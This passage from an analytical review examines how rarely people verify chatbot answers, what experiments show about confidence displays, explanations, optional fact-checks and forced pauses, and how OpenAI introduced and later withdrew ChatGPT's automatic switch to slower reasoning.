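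Users checked facts even less often when Claude produced an artifact, Anthropic's term for a finished product such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. They did so in 5.5% of those 1,209 conversations and in 9.2% of the rest, a difference unlikely to be due to chance with samples of this size. Users who got artifacts did put more work into directing Claude. They were more likely to state their goal at the start (64% against 49%) and to ask for improvements (94% against 85%).

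Anthropic offers three possible explanations. People may treat polished work as finished. Accuracy may matter less for many artifacts, such as the layout of an app. Or people may check artifacts in ways that the chat doesn't record, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The last explanation is strong for software, because running a program partly tests it, while opening a report doesn't test its figures. Separate checking rates for code and documents would help decide between the explanations. If the two rates were equally low, polish would look like the more likely cause.

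Anthropic's caveat about checks outside the chat also applies to the overall rate of 8.7%. If a user reads Claude's answer and then opens a textbook, the chat doesn't record it, so the rate is not an estimate of how often people check. And because the rate counts conversations, it doesn't measure what share of individual answers users checked.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked at individual answers instead. They collected 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to something that could be checked. A language model classified those replies, and in 28.7% of them the user asked for evidence, asked whether the answer was right, or disputed it.

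That category is much broader than Anthropic's, and much of it isn't verification. Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" doesn't check the answer against an outside source unless the chatbot then looks something up. But a user who disputes an answer may have just read a page that contradicts it. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were correct, so we can't tell from their data whether people questioned the ones that were wrong.

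In their data, as in Yazan's logs, questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Users who had just questioned one answer were about 25 percentage points more likely to question the next, but nearly all of that gap came from differences between conversations. Within a conversation, questioning one answer had little effect on whether users questioned the next.

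The wording of an answer gave little indication of whether the user would question it. Predictions based on features such as hedges, disclaimers and links scored 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the topic, the purpose of the conversation and how far along it was were slightly better but still poor, at 0.59. Heavily sceptical conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) and information seeking (12.4%) than in writing (5.2%). This may be because the stakes differ, or because an error is obvious when a computer fix fails.

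### Links that few people open

Many chatbots now put links beside their claims, so users don't have to find a source but still have to open and read it. Participants in the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) rarely opened the links. Even with ChatGPT, which had the highest rates in the study, they hovered over about 22% of references and clicked about 12%. They were still satisfied with the answers, even from systems whose references were less accurate.

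Some people look at an AI answer's citations instead of opening them to check the answer. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes interviews with 20 people who use AI to find news. Participants scanned the citations for names such as CNN or the *New York Times*, often without clicking, and believed the answer partly because of them. One called trust a "transitive property" that passed from CNN to the AI. But a chatbot can cite a reliable outlet and misreport what it published.

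The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports figures from 27 countries and territories. Of all respondents, 4% said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, against 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. But only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news at all, so roughly four in nine of those users said they click through always or often. That is far above the 12% in the user study. The two groups and their tasks differed, and the Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember how often they click or give the answer that sounds better.

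People who clicked through from a chatbot were less likely to want more detail than those who came from search or social media, and more likely to want to verify the news or learn about its source. About a third of people who use chatbots for news also ask them to judge how reliable a news source is.

### Accepting responsibility without checking

In April 2026, F-Secure surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain, more than 1,000 of whom used chatbots (*AI chatbots*, 2026). Among the users, 89.5% said that checking the answers was fully or mostly their own responsibility, but only 29.9% said they checked regularly. Another 34.6% said they checked sometimes, and 35.5% said they rarely or never did. F-Secure sells consumer security products and stands to gain if people worry about chatbots.

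The two answers can be consistent, although F-Secure sees a gap between belief and behaviour. A person can accept responsibility for an answer and still reasonably decide that a recipe or a birthday poem needs no check. If people skipped checks only on answers like these, 30% might even be too high.

The reasons people gave for not checking make this generous reading hard to defend. The most common was having no reliable source to check against (37.5%), followed by the answer already looking good enough (34.4%). Fewer people blamed the time it takes (19.2%) or said they didn't know how (15.4%). In a separate question, 47.3% agreed that if a response sounds right, they don't question it further. People who follow that rule will accept errors that sound right. One in five of those who did check asked the same chatbot again, which may well produce the same mistake.

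Among people who used chatbots for many kinds of tasks, 41.4% rarely or never checked the answers, compared with 25.8% of those who used them for only a few. Wide use may lead people to trust chatbots regardless of the task, or people who already checked little may have been more comfortable using chatbots for everything. F-Secure acknowledges that it can't tell which from its survey. It also claims that people check no more carefully when the subject is sensitive, but its published results don't break checking down by subject, and the claim conflicts with the reasons that Ryser's and Warren's respondents gave.

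Amel Bourdoucen, the F-Secure researcher who wrote up the survey, argues that telling people to be more careful won't fix the problem, because they already believe that checking is their job. The figures support this argument. Bourdoucen also says that the responsibility belongs with the companies that build the tools, but a survey of users can't settle that. One can hold the user responsible for an answer and still want the product to start the check, just as a driver remains responsible for a car that beeps when it drifts out of its lane.

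### Would training help?

The natural remedy is to teach people about AI's weaknesses, and 18% of Ryser's participants proposed training, guidelines or standards for users. The most relevant evidence comes from Yazan's experiment, which measured "chatbot literacy" by asking participants to rate their familiarity with seven terms, including "hallucination", "token" and "retrieval-augmented generation".

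When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of a correct answer rose by about half for each additional 0.9 points on the five-point literacy scale. When the chatbot was right, literacy made no clear difference, so it doesn't seem to have helped by making people reject everything. More literate participants did not clearly check more often, either on web pages or with other AI tools. Yazan and colleagues infer that literacy affects how people judge what they read more than whether they check. If so, training would make people more likely to catch an error when they check, but would barely change whether they check at all.

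That inference goes a little beyond the data. The estimate for page visits is so imprecise that it is compatible with anything from a modest decrease in the odds of a visit to a fourfold increase. The study also didn't train anyone. Participants rated their own knowledge after the task, and those who scored higher also used chatbots more, so their better answers might come from practice, or from whatever made them curious about the vocabulary. Learning the word "hallucination" may not help someone without those advantages. The researchers recommend teaching common AI terms, but finding out whether that works would require an experiment that teaches them to some participants and not to others.

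Only 15.4% of users told F-Secure they didn't know how to check, which suggests that teaching them how would have a limited effect. More people lacked a source to check against or saw no need to check. A course could help those who saw no need by showing them errors that sound right, preferably from their own field, and by encouraging them to decide in advance which kinds of answer they will always look up. A rule such as "every citation and every dose" doesn't depend on their suspecting an error.

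The behavior of the 16 academics suggests that training doesn't ensure people check. Evaluating sources is part of their profession, and several of them described verification as essential to honest research. When they did check, they used good methods, searching for a cited paper in Google Scholar, looking up its author's other work and comparing a claim with the original text. But they skipped checks on unfamiliar papers and put off other checks until later.

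## Experiments with confidence displays, optional fact-checks and forced pauses

A product can prompt its users while they read an answer, instead of training them, and still leave the judgement to them. It can show how confident the model is, offer a second opinion, or hold the answer back until the user has thought about the question.

Such a prompt can change how much people check or which answers they check. Checking randomly chosen answers can be a net loss, as in the first section's worked example, so a prompt is worth little unless it leads people to check the answers that are wrong.

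### A score for the answer, for each step or for each word

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Mauricio Villavicencio, Sitong Pan and Qianwen Wang compared three confidence displays. Their 192 participants, nearly all with a university degree and none in a medical job, answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which was right on four and wrong on four. Everyone read the same answers and could open the links in them or use a Google search panel on the page. One group of 48 saw no sign of the model's uncertainty, and three more groups of the same size each saw a different display.

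For the whole-answer display, the researchers asked the model to state its uncertainty as a number from 0% to 100% and showed the number as a red bar. For the step display, they had the model split its answer into a central claim and several arguments for or against it, and put a number on each. They adjusted these numbers with a published calibration method and drew the result as a diagram joining the claim to its arguments.

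The word display used the model's internal probabilities instead of its own estimate. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability as it goes. For a word made of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the score was

uncertainty = 1 − exp[(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n]

A word made of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would score about 29%. The display shaded higher-scoring words in darker red, and users could set a minimum score for shading.

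This score doesn't measure how likely a statement is to be false. A model may split its probability between "big" and "large" when either would be true, and it may give a high probability to a mistake common in its training data. Bo, Wan and Anderson warn in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) that people can't properly interpret such highlighting unless they know it concerns word choice, not meaning.

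| Display | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Final answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 82.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 55.1% | 76.6% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 51.9% | 82.0% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 57.3% | 88.6% | 64.8% |

The word display raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so the shading did not help people tell them apart. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people. Some participants used it to find words worth checking, while others called it "visual noise".

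The step display reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it opened links on 31.8% of questions and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% in the group with no display. Twelve of the 48 participants who saw the step display never verified anything, compared with five who had the whole-answer display and four who had the word display. One of the twelve said the AI tool already summarised all the key information. But the display's diagram contained only the model's own arguments and its uncertainty about them, so studying it did not verify the answer.

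The missing searches were mostly ones that nobody needed. People with the step display searched on 33.9% of questions when the AI was wrong and 15.7% when it was right. Without a display, the rate was 34.2% and did not clearly depend on whether the AI was right. So the diagram seems to have halved the needless searches and left the useful ones alone, which is what a good cue should do. The links are less encouraging. Clicks also leaned towards the wrong answers, but they fell so far overall that people probably opened fewer links on wrong answers too. (The published click rates for right and wrong answers are both well below the overall rate, so only their direction is safe to use.)

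The whole-answer display had a similar but weaker effect. Participants reported searching on 51.2% of the questions the AI got wrong and 39.7% of those it got right, though the logs showed no clear change in how much they searched overall.

Better-aimed searches did not lead to better answers, and none of the displays clearly improved accuracy. One reason is that the confidence scores were poor, because Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept answers on which the model was confident but wrong, as real models often are. The questions were also hard to settle by searching. One participant, who described verifying everything carefully and feeling very confident, got half of them right, no better than guessing. When checks catch so few errors, skipping them does little harm and should save time, but the groups did not clearly differ in time spent either.

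The three displays differed in their level of detail and in how the researchers calculated and drew the scores, so the experiment can't show that detail itself made the difference. It also tested many measures on only eight questions, and a few of its findings may be due to chance.

### Source documents, passages and explanations

Once someone has decided to check an answer, the material the product supplies affects how long the check takes and how many errors it catches. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, asked 162 people to judge 15 AI answers about three articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had produced these with a language model and edited them to look like the right ones. One article said that feeding predators had reduced their raids on nests from 53% to 22%, while the wrong answer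 reported a 35% rise in breeding success.

A third of the participants had the full article, a third had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the rest had an explanation written by a language model.

The researchers reported average accuracy and the average share of answers that people accepted. The two middle columns below are calculated from those averages and the 30% error rate, per 100 answers judged.

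| Aid | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Right answers rejected (of 70) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 8 | 6 | 85.7% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 6 | 11 | 83.1% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 18 | 1 | 80.8% |

People who read the explanation were nearly twice as fast as those who read the full article, and the five-point difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance. But they let through well over half of the errors, and their accuracy held up only because they hardly ever rejected a right answer. That makes explanations a poor choice for someone whose job is to catch errors. People who read the passages took 7.6 seconds longer per answer and caught about 12 more errors in every 100 answers, or roughly one for each extra minute of work. They also rejected about ten more right answers, which someone would then have to look at again.

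Participants who were given explanations trusted them no more than the other groups trusted their articles or passages. But they trusted the AI that produced the answers more (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups).

One part of the experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they instructed that second model to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, but a model told to look for errors would presumably have objected more often. The result is a warning about explanations that argue for an answer, and it provides little evidence about second models in general.

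The best aid also depends on the kind of answer. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, people were about equally accurate with all three. For lists and summaries, they did best with the full article, but its lead over the passages was not statistically clear. The researchers excluded responses from people who barely opened the material, so the results show how well checks work once people make them.

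Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, measured whether people would open the material. (The lead author, Greta Warren, is not the Warren of the American survey in the previous section.) They showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents that opened on the same page with a click. Of the 208, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies the researchers cite, 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources.

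Convenience and the task itself probably each explain part of that difference. Participants had to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, so their whole job was to assess the AI. In early trials, people concentrated so much on the documents that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and set a time limit of five minutes per claim.

Explanations reduced checking here too. Of the people who saw only the verdict and the certainty, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% or 57% of those who also got an explanation, depending on its type. People who got an explanation did not clearly follow wrong verdicts more often. The rate was 35.5% without an explanation, 39.5% with one that justified the verdict and 32.1% with one that described the AI's uncertainty. Some participants found the explanations useful for spotting errors in the AI's reasoning,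 because they could compare it with the documents.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier experiments, with 731 people in total, that may help reconcile these results. In those experiments, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

Warren's experiment showed that a confidence score can change people's behaviour even when it contains no information about which answers are wrong. The researchers balanced the claims so that the AI was right as often when its certainty was low as when it was high. People still followed 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts but only 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

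### Fact-checks that people could skip

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison between checks people request and checks they get regardless. The researchers showed 40 real political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to see the headlines alone, with a ChatGPT fact-check under each one, with a button that revealed the same fact-check, or with fact-checks written by people.

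ChatGPT 3.5, a 2023 model, produced the AI checks and was much better at identifying false headlines than true ones. It labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and the other two as "unsure". It labelled three of the 20 true headlines as true, four as false and 13 as "unsure", often because it had no information on the event. A reanalysis in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) puts its accuracy at 52% when "unsure" counts as a mistake.

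DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the percentage of true headlines that people believed minus the percentage of false ones. Always showing the AI check lowered discernment by 4.5 points (95% CI −10.0 to +0.9), and offering it behind a button lowered it by 0.3 points (95% CI −5.5 to +5.0). Neither change is clearly different from zero. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, so the choice of headlines and participants doesn't explain why the AI checks had no clear effect.

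The averages conceal some harm. When the AI check always appeared, belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 12.8 points. Belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points, and willingness to share them rose by 9.8. But people also became 11.1 points more willing to share the three true headlines that it had labelled correctly. With so few headlines in each group, the sizes of these effects could easily be different with another set.

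In the group asked whether they believed the headlines, people with the button opened an average of 21.6 of the 40 fact-checks. As in Yazan's experiment, few people were near the average. About half opened most of the checks, 37 on average, and the rest opened seven or eight. People did not clearly press the button more often for false headlines than for true ones, so making a check easy to get does not seem to help people decide when to get one.

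Participants who opened a check were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline than those who did not, even when ChatGPT had correctly called it false. Participants chose when to open a check and may have done so for headlines they already found plausible. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison therefore can't establish that the checks caused the difference.

The experiment offers less guidance on optional checks than its design suggests. The checker was so poor that the button helped mainly because people saw about half as many of the checker's verdicts. With a good checker, the same button would presumably lose about half of the benefit. Testing that would have required a group that could choose whether to see the human fact-checks, but everyone assigned to those saw them automatically.

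Newer models are much better fact-checkers. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) gave 705 Americans a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and searched the web. Each person rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, asked the chatbot about each one and then rated it again. The chatbot had a left-leaning and a right-leaning version, but the lean made little difference to how far people followed it. The chatbot labelled between 80% and 91% of the headlines correctly, depending on the version, the experiment and whether the headlines were true.

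When the chatbot was right, trust in true headlines rose by about one point and trust in false ones fell by about 0.8 points. When it wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about one point, as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. When it called a false headline true, trust rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points. The chatbot helped on balance because it was usually right. Even if it had wrongly called 20% of the true headlines false, average trust in true headlines would have risen by about half a point.

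One harm from the older experiment did not recur. When the new chatbot labelled a false headline "unverifiable", people trusted the headline less afterwards, by 0.5 points in one experiment and 0.7 in the other. The difference may come from the wording, since the new chatbot opened with a clear label, while ChatGPT 3.5 often described the event as possible before stating that it had no information about it.

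The accuracy figures are probably too high. He and colleagues took the false headlines from fact-checking sites and told the chatbot to cite such sites where possible, so it could often look up the verdict. It would do worse on a rumour that no one had yet investigated. Participants had to consult the chatbot about every headline, so the study did not test optional checks. It does remove one objection to automatic checks, which is that AI fact-checks are too poor to show people unasked.

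### Making people think before they accept an answer

To avoid jumping to conclusions, doctors sometimes use checklists or deliberately pause before settling on a diagnosis. Researchers call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. In AI tools, these interruptions make users think about a question before they can accept the AI's answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. In one forcing design, people had to answer before they saw the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they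 waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to press a button to see it. For comparison, other participants saw the suggestion immediately, and some of these participants also saw a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain.

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the ingredient it named 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the forcing designs. The forcing designs also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People who worked without AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

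Across all the meals, the interruptions brought no clear gain. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. These averages imply that when the AI was right, interruptions lowered the success rate from about 72% to 67%, presumably because some people rejected good advice. By Horvitz's formula from the first section, if interruptions do 5 points of harm when the AI is right and 19 points of good when it is wrong, they are worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 5 ÷ (5 + 19), or about 21%. The simulated AI's error rate was only slightly higher, at 25%. The estimate of harm is rough because it comes from rounded averages, but interrupting every answer from a more accurate AI could easily do more harm than good, even before counting the time it takes.

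The three forcing designs did not clearly differ. Committing to an answer first may be no better than having to wait, or the experiment may have been too small to show a difference.

People mildly disliked the interruptions. They rated the systems that used them as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also reported slightly less trust in the AI and less desire to use it often, but those differences could be due to chance. There was a clearer pattern across all the designs, in which people handled wrong advice best when using the systems they liked and trusted least. A company that picks its designs by asking users what they prefer could therefore choose one that makes them worse at handling wrong advice.

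Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of people who chose the best possible replacement from 2% to 11% in the group that enjoys such thinking, and from 3% to 6%, which is not a clear change, in the other group. The researchers concluded that forced thinking could widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for this is mixed, because both groups clearly improved on the simpler task of finding the right ingredient, the first from 8% to 29% and the second from 9% to 26%. The researchers also tested each group separately, and a clear gain in one group and an unclear gain in the other don't establish that the gains differ. Only the people who enjoy thinking liked the forcing designs less.

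Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The designs failed most clearly among people with a low need for cognition, which supports Buçinca's concern.

Bo and colleagues tested the effect of a further cue when everyone has to answer first. Their 400 participants attempted two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time. Some participants saw the advice unchanged. For others, the researchers added a reminder to verify it, shaded the words that the model had given a probability below about 61%, or removed the stated answer so that people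 had to work it out from the argument.

On the logic questions, people were right 36.0% of the time before the advice and 46.1% after it. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. With the shading or the hidden answer, they resisted more wrong advice, but they also seemed to reject more right advice. Only the reminder clearly improved how well they told right advice from wrong. On the jar task, no cue clearly improved this. None of the cues clearly changed final accuracy on either task.

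The success of the reminder is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the earlier argument that a standing warning merely replaces overreliance with underreliance. It comes from two questions in a session of about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues expect that people would learn to ignore a warning that appeared under every answer. They also chose questions that a search engine would not solve, so the reminder could make people think harder but could not send them to a source.

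Forced questions may work better when they concern something specific. AI tools increasingly set out a plan before they carry out a task. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review such plans, and the drafts based on them, for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted flaw, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind one of the steps, others had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, and some had to do both. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

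The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to people's mental load. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. Users thought the what-if question was more helpful, so their preference again did not match what worked. The assumptions question may have worked better because it directs attention to what the plan takes for granted, where a flaw is likely to be, while a what-if question can lead to interesting thoughts about a sound step.

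A gentler design shows people the evidence before the answer. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for food scientists that presents retrieved evidence first, to stop them from anchoring on the answer as Yazan's participants did. Six researchers who tried it examined the evidence first and traced some discrepancies back to their origin. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that they caught more errors than they would have otherwise. It did reveal that, with any design of this type, users can't notice that a fact is missing from the evidence if they don't already know it.

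### Cues that steer and cues that only add or subtract

Only the whole-answer score and the step diagram showed signs of directing people's checks towards wrong answers, and the evidence for both comes from one experiment with eight questions. Word shading made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. People opened fewer documents when they were given explanations, and they did not use the optional fact-check button selectively. The forcing designs changed what people did with an answer rather than whether they consulted a source. These designs reduced overreliance, but they also led people to reject some good advice.

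It makes sense that scores guide people's checking better than a button or a compulsory wait, since a score can differ from one answer to the next and the other two are the same for every answer. But a score guides people only as well as it separates right answers from wrong ones. Warren's participants followed a certainty figure that didn't separate them at all, so a company that displays a poor score may direct its users' attention to the wrong places.

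If a product has a good score, it could use the score to start a check itself. A user who is only shown the number may overlook it, misread it or, as some people did with the step diagram, treat it as a replacement for a check. Buçinca and colleagues proposed something similar for their interruptions, which they would reserve for the small share of cases where the system predicts a substantial benefit, based partly on the AI's uncertainty. The system would decide when to interrupt, and the user would still do the thinking. This would spare users most of the interruptions they dislike and avoid much of the harm to good advice.

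## ChatGPT's automatic switch to slower reasoning, and its withdrawal for free users

In August 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT an automatic switch that sent harder questions to a slower, more careful model. By mid-September 2026 it had removed the switch from all its plans for individuals, except for safety purposes.

A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers and may go back over them, but this is only rereading unless it also consults an outside source, such as the web. Slower reasoning is therefore not the same as verification, but it raises the same question of who decides when to use it. The extra care takes time and costs money, and either the user asks for it or the product starts it. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in September 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive disclosed how many people had been asking for slower reasoning.

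### What set off the switch

Before GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to pick one, such as o3, from a menu. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chooses between them. The router used four signals: the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's explicit intent, such as typing "think hard about this". The last signal let users start the slower reasoning without knowing a model's name. OpenAI promised in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that people would no longer need to choose the "right" model.

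OpenAI trained the router on records of when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct. Only the last measures error directly. People rarely switch models over a mistake they haven't noticed, and they may well prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. The system card does not give the weight of each signal. Its list of signals also leaves out the harm an error would do, so the router could treat a short question about a drug dose as an easy one.

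William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that routing dates from around 2018 and that outsiders can't know whether GPT-4 used a router too.

### From under 1% to 7%

According to a post by chief executive Sam Altman, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7% by 10 August. Among subscribers to Plus, which costs $20 a month, it had risen from 7% to 24%. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who quoted the post, took the earlier figures as a sign that few people had used the old menu to switch from the standard model, GPT-4o, to a more capable one.

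The figures show that when users had to request more careful processing, very few did on any given day, even among those who paid for ChatGPT. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) concluded that many people were not using AI to its fullest. That may be true, but some requests, such as one for a birthday poem, don't need a reasoning model.

Altman's figures show much less about the router. He counted people, not questions, so someone with one slow answer in a day counts the same as someone with twenty. If each free user sent five messages a day, a router that picked one message in 70 at random would reach about 7% of free users daily, and one that picked one in 19 would reach about 24%. Such random selection would be as poor a trigger as the random checks in the first section's worked example. The rise in use doesn't show how well the router chose questions. That would require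 knowing how often the reasoning model corrected a mistake that the fast model would have made, both on the questions the router selected and on those it left alone.

Another weakness of the Plus figure is that paying users could also select the new reasoning model from a menu, and some were probably trying it out in its first week. Free users had no such menu at launch, so their increase is better evidence of what the router did.

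### Complaints, and the return of manual modes

OpenAI withdrew several older models on the day it launched the router, so it is hard to separate anger about automatic switching from anger about losing GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, some users found the routing opaque and unreliable, and some suspected OpenAI of using it to steer expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI had also sharply cut the number of reasoning requests paying customers could make. Altman's figures count against the simplest version of that suspicion, since more people were getting reasoning than before, but a heavy user of o3 could still have been getting less.

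On 12 August OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and limited Plus subscribers to 3,000 Thinking messages a week. It also brought GPT-4o back for paying users. Users could now see which model had written an answer by hovering over the "Regenerate" button. Altman expected most people to stay with Auto.

A fact-check leaves visible evidence, such as a link or a highlight, but an answer doesn't show how much reasoning went into it. If users can't tell whether the slower model handled a question, they don't know whether to be more careful with the answer. This problem continued after the first complaints. OpenAI explained in a later help page that ChatGPT always displayed a record of its thinking when the user had selected Thinking, but might not when the automatic switch had led to only brief reasoning.

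Manual settings were not fully transparent either. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that in September 2025 the company let paying users choose how long the reasoning model thinks, because some had complained of slow answers. For Plus subscribers, the new default was shorter than the old one. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened two of the settings again because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. By mistake, it also shortened "Extended", the longest setting on the Plus plan. Plus subscribers who had chosen "Extended" got less thinking time than they had selected until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February, 25 days later.

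### Sensitive conversations

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing the router on conversations where the concern was the user's state of mind rather than the difficulty of the question. In a statement quoted by Willison, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such cases. The system switched temporarily, message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Turley was responding to people who had reacted strongly when they chose GPT-4o and another model answered.

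An automatic trigger is easier to justify for a user in acute distress than for a hard calculation, because someone in distress is unlikely to open a menu and select a more careful model. The objection is also stronger, since the switch overrides the user's explicit choice when a change of tone may feel like rejection.

On 3 October OpenAI began sending these conversations to its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, instead of the reasoning model. It had trained Instant to respond to distress as well as the reasoning model did, and Instant could answer sooner. When OpenAI later removed the router for free users, press reports listed the loss of this safeguard as a drawback. But according to the dates in the release notes, the reasoning model had stopped receiving most such conversations two months earlier.

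### December 2025: choice, speed and daily users

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan than Plus. After that, their questions went to the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI wrote in the release note that it made the change "To maximize choice".

That explanation is weak. According to the note, users could also *still* select Thinking, so the withdrawal removed an option and added none. A setting to turn the router off would have given them more choice, and OpenAI offered paying users one in March 2026.

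WIRED reported a different reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. A source familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told the magazine that user feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that the router might return once the technology improved. The first account rests on one unnamed source, but it is compatible with OpenAI's, since people who dislike waiting may both complain and come back less often. OpenAI also cited a preference for speed in its note on the January cuts in thinking time.

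The argument from speed is serious. Most people who ask a chatbot something want a reply now, and a router wastes their time if it makes them wait for an answer the fast model would have got right. This is like the harm, in Horvitz's calendar program, of acting when the user didn't want the service. But daily use reflects that harm more than the benefit, because users notice every long wait, while many never discover that a quick answer was wrong. A router that caught many errors could therefore still look like a failure in daily-use figures.

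ChatGPT already had a partial remedy, a button labelled "Answer now" that cuts the reasoning short. The Decoder argues that the button makes sense only as a way to raise engagement, and that people who want good answers should not use it. That seems too harsh, because users can know they are in a hurry without suspecting an error. Starting the slower reasoning automatically and letting the user stop it leaves each decision to a side that can judge it.

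### The Think button and the effort slider

Paying subscribers kept automatic switching for another nine months, with more and more of the decision passing to them.

| Date | Free and Go | Plus and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Automatic | Automatic, or chosen by hand |
| December 2025 | "Thinking" in a menu | No change |
| March 2026 | No change | Automatic switching becomes a setting |
| August 2026 | "Think" button | Slider for effort, with automatic switching still available |
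| September 2026 | No change | Slider only, except for safety |

The August changes came with an update to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for Plus and Pro, and a switch to GPT-5.6 Luna as the default for free users. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the slider as a way to choose how much thought goes into each response, and the button as a way for free users to get deeper reasoning on harder questions. The button is easier to find than a menu entry, but Google's double-check button was visible too, and users still have to recognise a harder question before pressing Think. A picture in the announcement shows the button beside a box headed "Get smarter answers", which offers both deeper reasoning and an upgrade to Plus, so the button also advertises Plus.

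On 14 September OpenAI ended automatic switching on the Plus and Pro plans. According to the October version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, typing "think harder" no longer changes the thinking level on those plans. Users had lost the only signal in the original router that let them ask for more thinking in their own words. In early December OpenAI still offered automatic extra thinking as a setting in ChatGPT Business, its plan for companies.

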